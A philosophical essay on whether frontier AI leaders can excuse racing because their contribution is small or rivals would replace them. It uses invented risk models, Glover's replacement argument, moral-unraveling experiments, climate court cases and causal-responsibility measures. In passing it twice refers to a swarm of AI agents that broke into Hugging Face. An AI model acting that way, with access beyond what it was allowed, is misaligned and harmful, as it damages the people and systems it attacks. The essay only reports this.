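Kagan's figure of 1/n depends on a sum. Let H(k) be the harm when k people act. The first person adds H(1) − H(0), the second adds H(2) − H(1), and so on, and these additions sum to the total harm. If every number of other people acting, from 0 to n − 1, is equally likely, the expected harm from your own act is exactly 1/n of the total. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, quotes Allan Gibbard making much the same point in 1971 about people who cheat during a gas shortage. Budolfson objects that the numbers are seldom equally likely, and that people often know this.

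Budolfson's example is Richard, who prints paper T-shirts in his basement. He prints 20,000 at the start of each month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and lets a neighbour have the rest cheaply to burn. If he ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next. Crossing that threshold adds 5,000 shirts, so by Kagan's reasoning a customer might expect to add about one. That would require a 1 in 5,000 chance that sales will land exactly on the threshold. If monthly sales follow a bell curve around 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, the chance is about one in 80 billion, and a customer should expect to add far less than a millionth of a shirt.

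Budolfson thinks that real markets are full of such buffers. Wholesalers sell spare meat for dog food, and ranchers respond to bad prices by feeding their cattle less before they breed fewer. The supply chain absorbs the effect of someone buying one fewer chicken. Switching off a light likewise has almost no chance of changing how much a power station generates. Budolfson argues that this is awkward for consequentialists, because it implies that farmers could make their products unobjectionable to buy by raising and wasting even more animals, so that no customer's purchase ever made a difference.

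Hedden replies that buffers move thresholds without removing them. If buffers make it rarer for a purchase to change production, they may also make each change larger, and over several years lower profits can drive ranchers out of business. A customer would also have to know roughly where the thresholds are to put the chance near zero. Budolfson stipulates where Richard's threshold is, but even experts don't know where the thresholds are for the world's chicken farms. The expected harm of a purchase may also outweigh its benefit even if it is far below the average harm. If a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred chickens, buying one chicken does more expected harm than good even if it adds only a hundredth of a chicken to expected production. Chappell (2020), in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences*, adds that buffers protect a customer only while other people's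 behaviour stays predictable, and people who are reconsidering what they eat for moral reasons have grounds to think that others may be doing the same.

Hedden is probably right about chickens, but concedes Budolfson's main point, that nobody can prove the 1/n figure without looking at the evidence. The evidence makes a large difference in the earlier invented example of five companies, whose combined risk rises from zero to 10% as they join the race one by one. A leader who has no idea how many of the four rivals will race should expect to add two percentage points to the risk by racing. If the leader is 60% sure that all four will race, and gives each smaller number a 10% chance, the expected addition is 1.25 points. A leader who is certain that all four will race should expect to add only half a point.

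These figures matter to non-consequentialists too. Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024), in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, argue that any account of why people should contribute to a joint effort must make the reason stronger as the expected benefit grows. They borrow a case from Nefsky, who thinks that an act can help without making a difference. Two starving hikers need food from a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. One passer-by has a $5 note, another has a $10 note and a third has only a quarter. Together the notes buy three bars, and adding the quarter doesn't buy any more. The first two passers-by have a strong reason to contribute and the third has hardly any, even though all three would be taking part. Nye and colleagues think the same holds if we describe the reason in terms of virtue or fairness,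 because otherwise we could not explain why people should put effective help before gestures.

### Five companies with separate risks

A frontier AI company's work creates danger directly, without intermediaries such as a butcher or wholesaler. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five companies runs a 2% risk of killing everyone, and that the risks are independent, meaning that learning whether one company had caused a disaster would not change our estimate of the risk from the others. The probability that all five avoid disaster is 0.98⁵, or about 0.9039, so the total risk is about 9.61%. With only four companies, it is about 7.76%. The fifth company therefore adds about 1.84 percentage points, calculated before rounding. In a population of 8 billion, that is about 148 million expected deaths.

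In this model, either everyone dies or nobody does. The figure of 148 million is the expected number of deaths, calculated by multiplying 8 billion deaths by the chance of about 1 in 54 that this company's participation determines which outcome occurs.

Each company that races adds to the danger, and there is no threshold number of companies at which the danger begins. A company that raced alone would add two points. With four rivals it adds slightly less, because there is a small chance that one of them would have killed everyone anyway. The leader therefore does not need to guess where a tipping point lies or how many companies will race. Kagan mentions cases like this in a footnote, where each person has a separate chance of setting off the harm whatever the others do, and says that the size of the group is then irrelevant, which is nearly true here.

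The no-difference argument is therefore very weak if the risks are independent. If we add up how much each of the five companies could reduce the risk by withdrawing, we get 9.22 of the 9.61 points, compared with only a quarter of the total in the earlier example. So we can object to almost all of the danger by objecting to what each company adds individually.

Kagan's formula weighs harms, such as the 148 million deaths, against benefits. Aylsworth and Pham (2020), in *Consequentialism, Collective Action, and Causal Impotence*, imagine a firm that tortures and kills a puppy after every ten orders of chocolate mousse. A customer with a 1 in 10 chance of placing the tenth order should refuse the mousse only if the puppy's suffering outweighs ten times the extra pleasure of eating mousse instead of a vegan chocolate bar. They conclude that arguments from thresholds cannot show what people in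 general should do.

Nefsky uses a similar thought against Kagan in a later survey. Suppose a thousand torturers have a single victim, and each enjoys a back massage for taking part. If each adds only a fifth of a barely noticeable pain, the massage seems to outweigh it, and nobody acts wrongly. Chappell replies that the torturers then gain more in total than the victim loses. The case is troubling because small pleasures for many outweigh agony for one, and it would be just as troubling if one person inflicted all the pain.

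A leader who appeals to benefits has to count them in the same way as harms, including only the good that this company would add to what the other four would achieve without it. If the rivals would find nearly the same cures at nearly the same time, most of the benefit of AI doesn't count, but most of the company's risk still does in the independent model.

In the model, the other four companies carry on as before when one withdraws. If they took over its work instead, the withdrawal might remove much less risk. Venkatesh (2023) notes in *Inefficacy, pre-emption and structural injustice* that an act can make no difference because somebody else would do something similar.

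### Risks that the companies share

The companies' risks may be linked. If the companies all train their systems in similar ways, a single flaw in the method could make every system dangerous. The table keeps each company's risk at 2% and varies only how far the companies share it.

| How the risks are related | Total risk with five | Total risk with four | Added by one company | Expected deaths it adds |
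|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9.61% | 7.76% | 1.84 points | About 148 million |
| Partly shared | 6.72% | 5.90% | 0.82 points | About 66 million |
| Fully shared | 2% | 2% | None | None |

In the partly shared case, the method has a 10% chance of having a serious flaw. If it does, each company independently has a 20% chance of causing the catastrophe. If it does not, none of them will. In the fully shared case, there is a 2% chance of a flaw that would make any one company's system fatal, so the danger is the same whether one company or five are racing.

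The no-difference argument is strongest when the risk is fully shared. If a leader were certain that at least one rival would carry on, stopping would save nobody, and Kagan could not object to carrying on. Chappell (2020) defends this result in *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable*. On this view, when everyone else is determined to do the harm whatever you do, a gesture that is bound to fail is pointless, and the fault lies with them. But Chappell also thinks that a moral theory has a problem if people can cause a disaster while all of them successfully follow it. Five leaders, each certain that the other four would carry on, could together keep the world at a 2% risk, or 160 million expected deaths, without any of them doing anything Kagan could object to. Parfit's 1984 principle about sets is still needed for this case.

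That example depends on the certainty that the other four companies will carry on. If there were even a 5% chance that they would all stop, one company's decision to carry on would add a tenth of a percentage point to the risk, or 8 million expected deaths. It is also hard to believe that the risk is fully shared. Similar methods may well have similar flaws, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July all belonged to one company. At least some of the danger seems to depend on what each company does with its own systems, so the real situation probably falls within the first two rows of the table.

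### From a condemned act to a blameworthy person

Some defenders of this argument move directly from expected harm to blame. Alastair Norcross, quoted by Budolfson, asks whether a one in ten thousand chance of making a difference is small enough to make eating chicken blameless, and answers "Not at all." Kagan, more cautiously, says that consequentialists condemn an act with bad expected results and think people should not do it, but he avoids calling it wrong or forbidden. Most such acts turn out to do no harm, and he leaves open exactly what the problem is with the harmless ones. Aylsworth and Pham assume for the sake of argument that expected value, wrongness and blame are closely tied, and note that other philosophers have criticised part of this assumption.

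There are good reasons to distinguish expected harm from blame. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people has the same expected harm as killing one person for certain. But an engineer who accepts that chance to keep a hospital supplied with power is not to blame in the way a murderer is, and may not be to blame at all. The calculation of expected harm leaves out what a person intended and how hard it would have been to refuse.

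It also takes the person's evidence as given, regardless of how they got it. Suppose two leaders each run a company that adds 148 million expected deaths. One has read her safety team's estimate and continues because she wants to be first. The other believes his company's systems are safe because his staff have hidden the test results from him. Someone with the full figures should want both companies to stop, but only the first leader is plainly to blame for continuing. The second may have an excuse, unless he made it clear to his staff that he did not want to hear bad news.

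## The excuse that someone else would do it

In the model of five companies with independent risks, a company that withdraws removes 1.84 points of risk because the other four carry on as before. But leaders who call stopping futile often think that rivals would hire their staff, win their customers and do the dangerous work their company gave up. This is the replacement excuse, the claim that one may do something harmful because someone else would otherwise do it.

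The excuse that someone else would do it is easy to confuse with the claim that one's contribution is too small to matter. A torturer who presses one button among a thousand can point to how little his press adds. A hired killer causes the whole death himself, but he may know that his client would have found another killer the same afternoon. Pointing out that small contributions add up doesn't answer his excuse, because he can admit that he did all of the harm and still say that the victim would have died anyway.

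Despite its name, the replacement excuse would be a justification if it were sound, as the no-difference argument would.

### The weapons scientist

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in his 1975 paper *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*. His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else will take the job if he does not. Glover points out that a hired killer or a police torturer could say the same, since there is always somebody else willing to do their work. Few of us would take the excuse seriously from them, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it if we judge acts by the difference they make.

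Glover first deals with people who say their act makes too small a difference. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each takes one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they have scruples, so each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, and the bandits go home full, believing they have harmed nobody. To avoid this conclusion, Glover proposes a principle of divisibility, under which, if a hundred acts like mine together do a noticeable harm, I have done a hundredth of it. The principle rebuts the bandits' excuse, as Parfit's similar argument rebutted the torturers' nine years later, but it doesn't rebut the scientist's, because his work may be very harmful.

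Asking what would happen if everybody did the same does not help much either. The philosopher David Lyons argued that this question must describe the act fully, including whatever other people do that affects its results. So the scientist should ask what would happen if biologists took weapons jobs whenever an equally qualified person would otherwise take them, rather than what would happen if all biologists worked on weapons. The answer seems to be that nothing would get worse. Other philosophers wanted the description to leave out some of what other people do. Glover replies that this approach can recommend disastrous acts, as when a country disarms because it would be best if every country did, and its neighbours destroy it.

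His own answer is to look at the other effects of taking or refusing the job. The scientist could look for useful research instead. The next candidate probably would not have done any, because that person does not choose work for its usefulness. If the scientist refuses on principle, colleagues who respect him may think a little less of weapons work, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and secretly works as slowly as he can, he will have to deceive people every day, and may find it hard not to do the same outside the laboratory.

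Some of these effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls them spirals. For example, when people stop buying a currency, confidence in it falls, so more people stop buying it. Usually nobody can tell beforehand where a spiral will start or how fast it will go, so anyone who cares about results has to allow for the chance of starting one or contributing to it.

These considerations often defeat the excuse, but Glover does not think they always do. He accepts that a scientist with a large family, no influence over his colleagues and almost no chance of other work may take the job if the side effects favour it. He prefers this view to an absolute ban on weapons research and to what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after a line in the novelist's Nobel lecture about letting the lie come into the world, "but not through me". Following that principle can mean keeping one's hands clean while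 leaving other people worse off.

On blame, Glover insists on judging people separately from their acts. In an example from Bernard Williams, soldiers are about to shoot twenty prisoners, but will free nineteen if a passing traveller shoots one. Glover thinks the traveller should shoot. But if the traveller could not bring himself to do it, we would see an admirable trait that was too strong in him. If he refused because he had read that he should protect his integrity, even when nineteen more people would die, we would think less of him.

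A leader whose company is perfectly replaceable may add no danger by racing. But if that leader would race just as eagerly without any rivals, the excuse that someone else would do it is not the reason for racing, and we can criticise the leader's indifference to the danger even if the outcome would have been the same.

Others deny that replaceable people may do as they like. *Replaceable Lawyers and Guilty Defendants* (2017) argues that a lawyer acts wrongly in defending someone who ought to be punished if the lawyer expects that an equally able colleague would otherwise take the case. It holds that this is true even if the client's right to a defence outweighs any rights the defence infringes, and even if the defence does more good than harm. This view has some appeal, because the client would get a good defence without this lawyer. Similarly, if an AI leader's rivals would do all the same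 harm, as the leader claims, they would presumably find most of the same cures too, so the leader's work is not needed for most of the cures.

### What the substitute has to be like

A person who says someone else would do it can fully answer the objection about extra harm only if the substitute is certain to step in, would act just as fast, and would do at least as much harm. If any of these conditions fails, the person still makes a difference.

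Suppose a company withdraws and its four rivals take up 90% of the risk it would have added, perhaps by hiring its researchers and rushing to serve its customers. Its withdrawal then reduces the total risk by only a tenth of 1.84 percentage points, or 0.18 points, but that still prevents about 15 million expected deaths. The table applies the same calculation to other rates of replacement.

| Share of the abandoned risk that rivals take up | Risk the company adds by carrying on | Expected deaths it adds |
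|---|---|---|
| None | 1.84 points | About 148 million |
| 50% | 0.92 points | About 74 million |
| 90% | 0.18 points | About 15 million |
| 99% | 0.02 points | About 1.5 million |
| 100% | None | None |

A leader who is unsure about the rate should use the probability-weighted average of the possibilities. If rivals are equally likely to take up all of the risk or half of it, the average is 75%. Carrying on then adds 0.46 percentage points to the risk, or about 37 million expected deaths. So a leader can think it quite likely that rivals would replace the company completely and still bear serious responsibility for carrying on.

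How quickly rivals would replace the company matters even if they are certain to replace it completely. If they needed six months to take over its share of the danger, its withdrawal would delay 148 million expected deaths by six months each, a total of 74 million years of life. Governments and safety researchers would also have six more months to work. A leader who expects AI to save many lives can count the delay in those benefits against withdrawing, but cannot ignore the delay in deaths.

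A more careful substitute would do less harm than the person who withdraws, but a more reckless one might do so much more harm that withdrawing would increase the total risk, which is what people who make the better-with-me argument claim would happen.

### How replaceable a leading AI company is

The leading AI companies look easy to replace if we judge them by their products. Artificial Analysis, which independently tests AI models, put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of its index on 28 October 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place in November. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), the firm ranked another Google model third, behind Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. That model scored about as well as Fable 5.2 as a coding agent, at roughly half the cost per task. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download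 and run, come from Chinese companies and are only some months behind. If any one company closed, its customers could switch to another company's models.

Evidence from inside the companies supports the excuse less well. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, most likely because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. That precaution is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that rivals would do the same work just as soon without Anthropic.

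A faster pace can also help the companies behind the leader. If a company that is six months behind at the old speed also doubles its speed, it needs only three months to reach the point where the leader is today. METR's estimate covers only Anthropic, so it doesn't show whether the others are speeding up as much.

Using the rankings to support the excuse has a more basic problem. They suggest that rivals are already building similar systems, but a rival that would have built its system anyway does not replace a company that withdraws. In the independent model, the total already includes each rival's own 2% risk. A company that withdraws removes its 2% risk, and the rivals replace it only if they take bigger risks than they otherwise would have, for instance by training more models or testing them less.

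How much this helps the leader depends on the source of the danger. If the danger is accidents with a company's own systems, like the swarm of agents that broke into Hugging Face, then equally capable rivals are a poor excuse, because they add accidents of their own. If the danger comes from anyone reaching a certain level of capability, it matters much more how soon the next company would get there, and the rankings suggest a delay of weeks or months.

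The leading company also has some control over how quickly others replace it. If it shuts down, its rivals can acquire thousands of chips and hire some of the world's most experienced researchers. If it stops training more capable models but keeps its staff and chips busy with safety work, its rivals gain much less. "If we closed, others would take our place" may therefore be true without being a good reason to carry on at full speed.

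Nobody outside these companies can calculate the rate precisely. It is probably well above zero, since customers and investors would not give up on AI. It would be 100% only if rivals could expand their dangerous work immediately and without limit, and nothing in the rankings shows that they can.

### Whether the excuse makes itself true

Suppose each of the five leaders says that if their company stopped, the others would carry on and take up 90% of the work it gave up. All five may be right, but only because all five rely on the excuse. One company withdrawing alone would remove 0.18 points of risk, and five such reductions add up to 0.92 points. If all five stopped, nobody would be left to take up the work, and the risk would fall by the full 9.61 points. Counting only the difference each company makes alone therefore leaves out more than nine tenths of the risk. It seems too convenient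 that the five leaders can together create the facts that excuse each of them.

The reply is that one company's refusal does not change this. If the other four would carry on, a leader who stops lowers the risk by 0.18 points, however bad the others' reasons are. A villager who knows the neighbours will empty the well by evening cannot keep any water in it by going thirsty, even if each neighbour draws water only because the rest do.

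I think the reply is right about rivals who are set on racing whatever happens.

This condition is hard to meet. If the rivals race only because they expect everyone else to race, they would not carry on regardless. Suppose five companies would each slow down if the others verifiably did, as Anthropic's research institute expects Anthropic would. If one stopped, the others would not be certain to take its place. Each company would lack assurance that the rest would slow down, and that problem belongs to the trap argument.

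Even a small chance that rivals will follow can change how much risk a company removes by stopping. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the other four will stop because one company has, and a 95% chance that they will take up 90% of its risk. Stopping then lowers the risk by 0.66 percentage points on average, or about 52 million expected deaths, and nearly three quarters of that reduction comes from the chance of being followed. Stopping could also lead rivals to speed up, if they saw a chance to take the lead. A company's leader has to estimate both effects rather than assume that rivals will not react.

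Glover ends his paper by advising that where the no-difference argument succeeds, it is sometimes better not to publish the fact. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick made a similar remark. An obscure scientist might use the excuse quietly and influence nobody, but the head of a frontier AI company who tells a newspaper that rivals would carry on is also telling those rivals to expect the speaker to carry on too.

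### What people do when others would step in

Economists have tested how far people act on this reasoning. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) offered people in Bonn, mostly students, €10 to agree to the killing of a healthy young mouse. They showed everyone a video of mice being gassed. Of the 124 people who each decided alone about one mouse, 46.0% took the money. Another 128 decided in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Anyone who chose to kill received €10, and all eight mice died if even one person did so. In the groups, 58.6% chose to kill. Every group had at least one person who did, so all the groups' mice died.

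The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would normally have been gassed, but the participants learned this only afterwards. So each participant who refused when deciding alone saved a mouse that would otherwise have died.

Falk and colleagues also asked people in the groups how likely it was that all seven others would refuse, because their own choice would affect whether the mice lived only in that case. The less likely they thought this was, the more often they chose to kill. But 17.9% of those who were certain that their choice would make no difference still turned the money down.

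A second experiment replaced the mice with a charity for children with cancer. When people decided alone whether to keep €10 or have €15 go to the charity, 39.7% kept the money. In groups of eight, where a single selfish choice cancelled the group's €120 donation, 58.3% kept it. When the groups unexpectedly had to choose again, after learning that their donation was lost, the share rose by 12.5 percentage points. In a third version, people chose one after another and could see earlier choices. Once somebody had taken the money, nearly everyone after them took it too.

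These results show how people's belief in the excuse can make it true. Some people will choose to kill in any case, which makes it less likely that anyone else's refusal will save the mice. Others then give up refusing, which lowers the chance further. Falk and colleagues call this "moral unraveling". From people's choices and beliefs, they estimate that only 8.9% would have agreed to kill eight mice for €10 if deciding alone. Most participants apparently valued the mice at more than €10, yet no group saved them.

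The people who took the money were not necessarily fooling themselves. If 41.4% of people refuse, the chance that seven others all refuse is about 0.2%, so refusing €10 saves on average about a sixtieth of a mouse, or one mouse per €600. Someone who would gladly give up €10 to save one mouse might reasonably take the money at that rate. In the charity experiment, participants greatly overestimated, rather than underestimated, the chance that their choice would matter.

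Other experiments test whether people rely less on the excuse when they know that others would condemn the act. Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir compared situations in which another participant could take a selfish action if the first did not with situations in which nobody else could. The working paper *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017) reports that people did not use the excuse if a social norm marked the action as immoral, but that without such a norm they acted more selfishly when someone else could step in. In a talk on the same research, *Social Norms and the Replacement Logic* (2015), Bartling described people under a clear norm as behaving as if they looked only at their own conduct, and people without one as looking at the outcome. In the more cautious published version, *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (2023), Bartling and Özdemir say only that their data are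 consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the effect of the excuse.

A market experiment by Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, seems to support that caution. Five buyers and five sellers traded for money, and each trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 to UNICEF for measles vaccines. In one version, each person could trade only one unit, so a person who held back could reduce the total. In another, any trader could serve the whole market, so nobody could prevent a trade by refusing it. With the one-unit limit, 16% of people tried to make trades that earned very little compared with the loss to UNICEF. When any trader could serve the whole market, 83% did. People in both markets considered trading about equally inappropriate, so those in the second market still believed in the norm even though most did not follow it.

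Merely reading the excuse may make people more likely to act on it. Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, asked 2,414 people in Germany to make choices such as whether to travel from Munich to Paris by plane for €85 or by train for €110. A random draw turned some of the choices into real payments to the participant or real donations to cut emissions. Some people also read that the flight would leave anyway and that someone else might take the seat. In preliminary results, people who read such statements chose the cheaper, more polluting option more often, and were more inclined to think that others would do so. The excuse depends on a much stronger claim, that someone else *would* take the seat.

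Observers may also consider how replaceable a person was when they judge that person's responsibility. *If not me, then who?* (2024) sets out a psychological model in which observers imagine someone else in the person's place and ask whether the outcome would have changed. The model predicts that observers hold a person more responsible the harder that person would have been to replace.

This evidence cannot settle whether the excuse is good. People who drop it because others disapprove may have recognised a bad argument or may only fear the disapproval, while those who act on it may be rationalising or may have worked out the odds correctly. The experiments do give people a reason to distrust their own use of the excuse, since people use it when they can make money and on weak evidence that anyone would replace them. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who went to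 prison over the collapse of the energy company Enron, as saying that if he had objected, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it".

### Two courts on market substitution

Fossil fuel companies have made the same excuse in court, where it is called market substitution. In *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning* (2019), a company that wanted to dig an open-cut coal mine near Gloucester, New South Wales, argued that steelmakers would otherwise buy their coal from other mines, so refusing permission would not lower the world's emissions. Brian Preston, the chief judge of the state's Land and Environment Court, rejected the argument because the company had not shown that new mines in countries such as India or Indonesia would make up for the coal left in the ground. He added that an unacceptable impact does not become acceptable because a hypothetical and uncertain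 alternative might have the same impact. He refused permission for the mine, also citing its effects on the landscape and the local community.

The Hague Court of Appeal gave the argument more weight in November 2024, in a case between Shell and the environmental group Milieudefensie. In 2021 a lower court had ordered Shell to cut its net emissions, including those from customers burning the fuel it sells, to 45% below 2019 levels by 2030. The appeal judges agreed that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions but overturned the order. One of their reasons was that Shell could meet the target for its customers' emissions by no longer reselling fuel it buys from other producers. Other companies would then sell that fuel instead, and customers would burn just as much. Milieudefensie took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court in 2025.

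The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. If one trader stops reselling fuel that others have produced, another can sell the same fuel almost immediately, so substitution is almost certain and just as harmful. The coal from a mine that never opens is harder to replace, because somebody has to dig more elsewhere. The Hague judges themselves said that Shell's planned investments in new oil and gas fields might conflict with its duty. The parties also had to prove different things, because the mining company wanted permission to do something harmful, while Milieudefensie wanted a court order. The judges would not issue an order that they expected to achieve nothing.

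Replacement can also be partial. In a 2024 case that Sarah Finch brought against Surrey County Council over an oil well, the UK Supreme Court cited an estimate from a United Nations report that each barrel left in the ground lowers world consumption by 0.2 to 0.6 barrels in the long run. On that estimate, other producers would replace only 40% to 80% of the oil, so a producer who pumps it is still responsible for adding to world consumption.

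These decisions concerned permits and court orders rather than moral blame, but the contrast between trading and producing also applies to AI. A firm that only resells access to another company's model could leave the market without changing which models exist. A frontier AI company is more like the mine, because it creates systems that would not otherwise exist. If it stopped, its rivals would have to do more than they had planned to create the same danger. Because that danger is to other people's lives, a leader who argues that rivals would do so should have to show it.

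## Contributing to a harm that would have happened anyway

Suppose a company's leader can show that withdrawing would save nobody, because rivals would take over all of its dangerous work and do it just as fast and just as recklessly. If the company continues, it could still be the one that causes a catastrophe. In the same way, a hired killer still kills his victim even if the client has a second killer waiting who would otherwise do it.

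### How to cause something without making a difference

Courts in the English-speaking world usually ask whether the harm would have happened but for what the defendant did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes this "but-for" test as by far the dominant one. The test goes wrong in cases of overdetermination, such as that of the two shooters. If two fires, each big enough to destroy a house, merge and burn it down, the test implies that neither fire destroyed it.

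In the 1980s, Richard Wright developed a better test from an idea by the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under his NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", an act is a cause of an outcome if it belongs to a set of conditions that were actually present and together enough to produce the outcome, and the rest of the set would not have been enough.

Wright and Puppe (2016) use the two fires to show why this works better. The northern fire, the wind, the fuel in its path and the lack of rain or firefighters were together enough to destroy the house. Without the northern fire, the other conditions in that set would not have been enough, so the northern fire is a cause. The southern fire is a cause too, because it belongs to a similar set of its own. By the same reasoning, each of Parfit's two shooters killed the man.

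The answer changes if the northern fire destroys the house before the southern fire arrives. Any set of conditions in which the southern fire destroys the house must include the house still standing when that fire arrives, and this condition is not met. The northern fire has pre-empted the southern one, so the southern fire is not a cause of the destruction.

The same distinctions apply to AI companies. If two companies' systems act at the same moment and each does enough to kill everyone, both companies cause the deaths. If one company's system kills everyone on Monday and a rival's would have done so on Friday, only the first company causes them. If the rival would have built such a system only if the first company had not, the rival has not yet done anything that could have caused the deaths.

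Courts follow a similar pattern, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If two defendants each did enough to cause the harm, courts hold both liable. If there were three and any two would have been enough, they hold all three liable. They do not hold a defendant liable if somebody else's act caused the harm before the defendant's act could. Courts are more lenient about omissions. If a garage fails to repair a car's brakes and the driver never tries to use them, either failure is enough for the car not to stop, and most courts would hold neither party liable for the crash. Training and releasing a dangerous model is an act, though this leniency might tempt a company's leader to describe racing as a mere failure to stop the race.

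Scholars have largely accepted the NESS test. Fumerton and Kress (*Causation and the Law*, 2001) called Wright's work the most successful and influential in the area, and Wright (*Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, 2021) reports that courts increasingly accept the test once they learn of it. The main dispute is about what "sufficient" means. The computer scientist Halpern (*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, 2014) discusses a case in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison can work. Wright would say that the poisoning was not sufficient, because Pamela also had to be alive when the poison took effect. Halpern replies that Claire's poisoning the tea and Pamela's drinking it were already sufficient for her death, because either the poison kills her or she is already dead when it would take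 effect. He thinks the test needs an explicit model of which events depend on which others.

This is a fair objection to NESS as a definition, but it does not help a leader whose company was one of several sufficient causes. When lightning and an arsonist each do enough to start a forest fire, Halpern's own definition, like NESS, counts both as causes.

### What else responsibility requires

A cause need not be responsible for anything, as the lightning shows. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2012), the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees set out three conditions that a person must meet to be responsible for an outcome that several people produced together:

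- The person is an agent, who can make plans, act on intentions and tell right from wrong.
- What the person did was a cause of the outcome, by the NESS test.
- The person had an eligible alternative, meaning something else they could reasonably have done that was less likely to contribute to the outcome.

The third condition can be met even if the person could not have prevented the outcome. A leader who could have stopped training frontier models could have avoided contributing to the catastrophe, even if rivals would have caused it anyway. The leader can still make the trap argument that stopping would have required too great a sacrifice to be a reasonable option.

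*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes two factories that each hold 20 kg of a pollutant, when 15 kg is enough to kill the fish in a river. Both dump their waste and the fish die. Neither factory could have guaranteed that the fish would live, because the other's waste was enough to kill them. If people are responsible only for what they could have been certain to prevent, nobody is responsible for the dead fish.

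The same gap can appear in clemency decisions. In many American states, a prisoner on death row is spared only if a clemency board and the governor both agree. If both refuse and the prisoner turns out to be innocent, then by the strict test neither is responsible for the execution, as Jiang and Naumov (2025) point out in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, prove that when everyone can see the earlier decisions, a procedure avoids such gaps only if somebody always has the power, at some stage, to settle the matter either way. No AI leader has that power over the whole industry. By the strict test, five leaders could destroy the world without any of them being responsible, which is a good reason to prefer Braham and van Hees's condition.

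Jiang and Naumov propose their own remedy, which is to ask who is responsible for the gap. Suppose one factory decides first and the other can see its choice. The first factory could hold back, which would give the second sole control over whether the fish live. If it dumps its waste instead, it is responsible for the fact that nobody can be held to account. An AI leader's refusal could have a similar effect. If four of five companies stopped, the leader of the fifth could no longer say that nobody controlled the outcome.

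Someone who meets all three of Braham and van Hees's conditions may still deserve no blame. The traveller who shoots one prisoner so that the soldiers will free nineteen others causes a death and could have refused, but Glover thinks he does the right thing.

A causal contribution can also be too trivial to matter. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) imagines two villains flooding a canal to drown a man who cannot swim. You jump in to rescue him, and your body raises the water by an amount that could not make things worse for him. Nefsky uses the case against the view that anyone who adds to the water takes part in the drowning. Your body might also pass the NESS test, because it and slightly less water might together have been enough to drown him. So a contribution that passes the test does not always give a person even a weak reason to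 hold back. This gives a frontier AI company little excuse, since its contribution alone may be enough to kill everyone.

### Whether responsibility shrinks as more companies join

Many people feel less responsible when others are doing the same thing. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a way to measure this. If an act is not a cause of an outcome, its degree of responsibility is zero. If it is a cause, the degree is

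1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the act decisive, so that the outcome would depend on it.

Their main example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets all eleven votes, no single vote is decisive. Five other voters would have to switch sides to make the result 6–5, and then one more switch would change the winner. So k is 5, and each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the result is 6–5, k is 0 and each of the winner's six voters has a degree of 1. Those six degrees add up to six, so they are not the kind of shares of a total that Parfit rejected.

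Now suppose that five companies simultaneously release systems, each of which is enough to kill everyone. One company's decision would have been decisive only if the other four had not released their systems, so k is 4 and each company's degree of responsibility is 1/5. With ten companies, the degree falls to 1/10.

Blame does not seem to decrease in the same way. If a company alone at the frontier releases a fatal system, its degree of responsibility is 1. If its leader first gives a copy to a second company, which releases it at the same moment, the first company's degree drops to 1/2. Yet giving away the copy does not seem to halve the leader's blame.

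The formula also assigns companies a lower degree of responsibility when their systems are more dangerous. If two companies' systems are fatal only in combination, each company is decisive and has a degree of 1. If each system is fatal by itself, each company has a degree of only 1/2.

Chockler and Halpern do not claim to measure moral blame. They leave out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them, and suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They also note a principle of American law that a defendant's responsibility does not decrease because another wrongdoer caused the same injury. Halpern later mentions that 1/2ᵏ might sometimes match people's intuitions better than 1/(k + 1). Using that formula would cut the figure for each of the five companies from 1/5 to 1/16, although nothing about the companies or their leaders would change.

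They have a separate measure, "degree of blame", which takes account of what a person knows. It is the person's average degree of responsibility across all the situations they think possible, weighted by how probable they think each one is. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and each knows only that one of the ten rifles holds a live bullet, the marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

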